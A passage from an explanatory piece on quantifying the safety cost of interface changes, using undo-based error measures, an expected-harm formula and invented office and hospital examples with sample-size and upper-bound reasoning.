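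They also varied how quickly the clinician had to cancel and reorder. Allowing five minutes to cancel and two to reorder gave 5,643 events, about 90 percent of them real. Allowing 30 and 10 minutes gave 13,186 events, about 86 percent of them real, and cut the number of orders a trial would need from about 130,000 to 61,000. A measure with a slightly higher share of false positives can therefore be much more useful.

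The equivalent in a workspace is an undo, or a user opening a file, closing it within seconds and opening another. Developers should telephone or message some of these users too, because someone may undo a change only out of curiosity. The greater danger is treating a low undo rate as evidence of safety. Suppose a silent version of a feature misplaces 1,000 files and users notice 10 percent of them, while a version with clear notices misplaces 600 and users notice half. If users undo every mistake they notice, the silent version produces 100 undos and the other produces 300. A company that ranked the two by undo rate would choose the silent version, even though it misplaces more files and users notice fewer of them.

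To estimate how many errors go unnoticed, the developer has to pick moved items at random and ask their owners whether each is in the right place, or check whether people acted on the messages that the software filed away.

### Putting the results together

The safety cost over a year is

expected harm = exposure × change in error probability × severity × chance of non-recovery

Exposure is the number of occasions on which the change could cause an error. The change in error probability is the probability of an error under the new layout minus the probability under the old one, so errors that would have happened anyway don't count. The chance of non-recovery is the share of errors that nobody corrects in time, and severity is the average harm those errors cause. The field logs provide the exposure, the experiments and trials provide the two probabilities, and people who know the work have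 to judge the severity.

All the numbers in the following two cases are invented. An office uses software that refiles documents, and a hospital uses an ordering screen that moves likely drugs to the top of a list. Both features save an average of 1.5 seconds each time:

| | Office | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure per year | 400,000 file openings | 2,000,000 drug orders |
| Increase in error probability | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
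| Extra errors per year | 400 | 40 |
| Chance of non-recovery | 5% | 5% |
| Unrecovered errors per year | 20 | 2 |
| Severity | 3 hours of rework | 1-in-4 chance of serious injury |
| Expected harm per year | 60 hours | 0.5 serious injuries |
| Time saved per year | 167 hours | 833 hours |

In the office, people also spend about two minutes correcting each of the other 380 errors, or 13 hours in all. The feature still saves 94 hours a year, so it is probably worth having.

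The hospital's feature causes a fiftieth as many errors per use and saves five times as much time, but it seriously injures a patient every two years on average. A study of speed would not reveal this, because even if each of the 40 extra errors took a staff member an hour to deal with, the average saving would fall only from 1.50 to 1.43 seconds per order.

A study of errors might not reveal it either. If doctors already order the wrong drug once in 10,000 orders, the feature raises the rate to 1.2 in 10,000. By the sample-size formula, a trial would need about 4.3 million orders in each group, more than four years of this hospital's orders altogether. Several hospitals would have to share the trial, or it would have to count near misses, which occur more often.

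Until they have, the calculation should use the highest plausible error rate as well as the best estimate. When a test finds no errors in *N* independent selections, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*N*, with 95 percent confidence. A laboratory test with 5,400 selections and no serious error would be too small to rule out as many as 1,100 extra errors a year in this hospital, 56 of which would reach a patient.

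It is also important to calculate harm separately for different kinds of error, because the errors people miss may be the ones that do the most damage, and multiplying overall averages hides this. Suppose that 30 of the hospital's 40 errors involve harmless drugs, and staff catch all of them. The other ten involve dangerous drugs, and staff miss two. The chance of non-recovery across all 40 errors is still 5 percent, as in the table. But if an analyst also averages severity across all 40, it falls from 1 in 4 to 1 in 16, and the expected harm is 0.125 injuries a year instead of 0.5.

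With separate figures, the hospital can also see what to fix. If the dangerous drugs account for 5 percent of orders, it can keep them in fixed places and let the software rearrange the rest, provided those moves don't shift the dangerous drugs or put other drugs where doctors expect the dangerous ones. The hospital would lose about 42 of the 833 hours saved each year and, on these numbers, avoid all the expected injuries.
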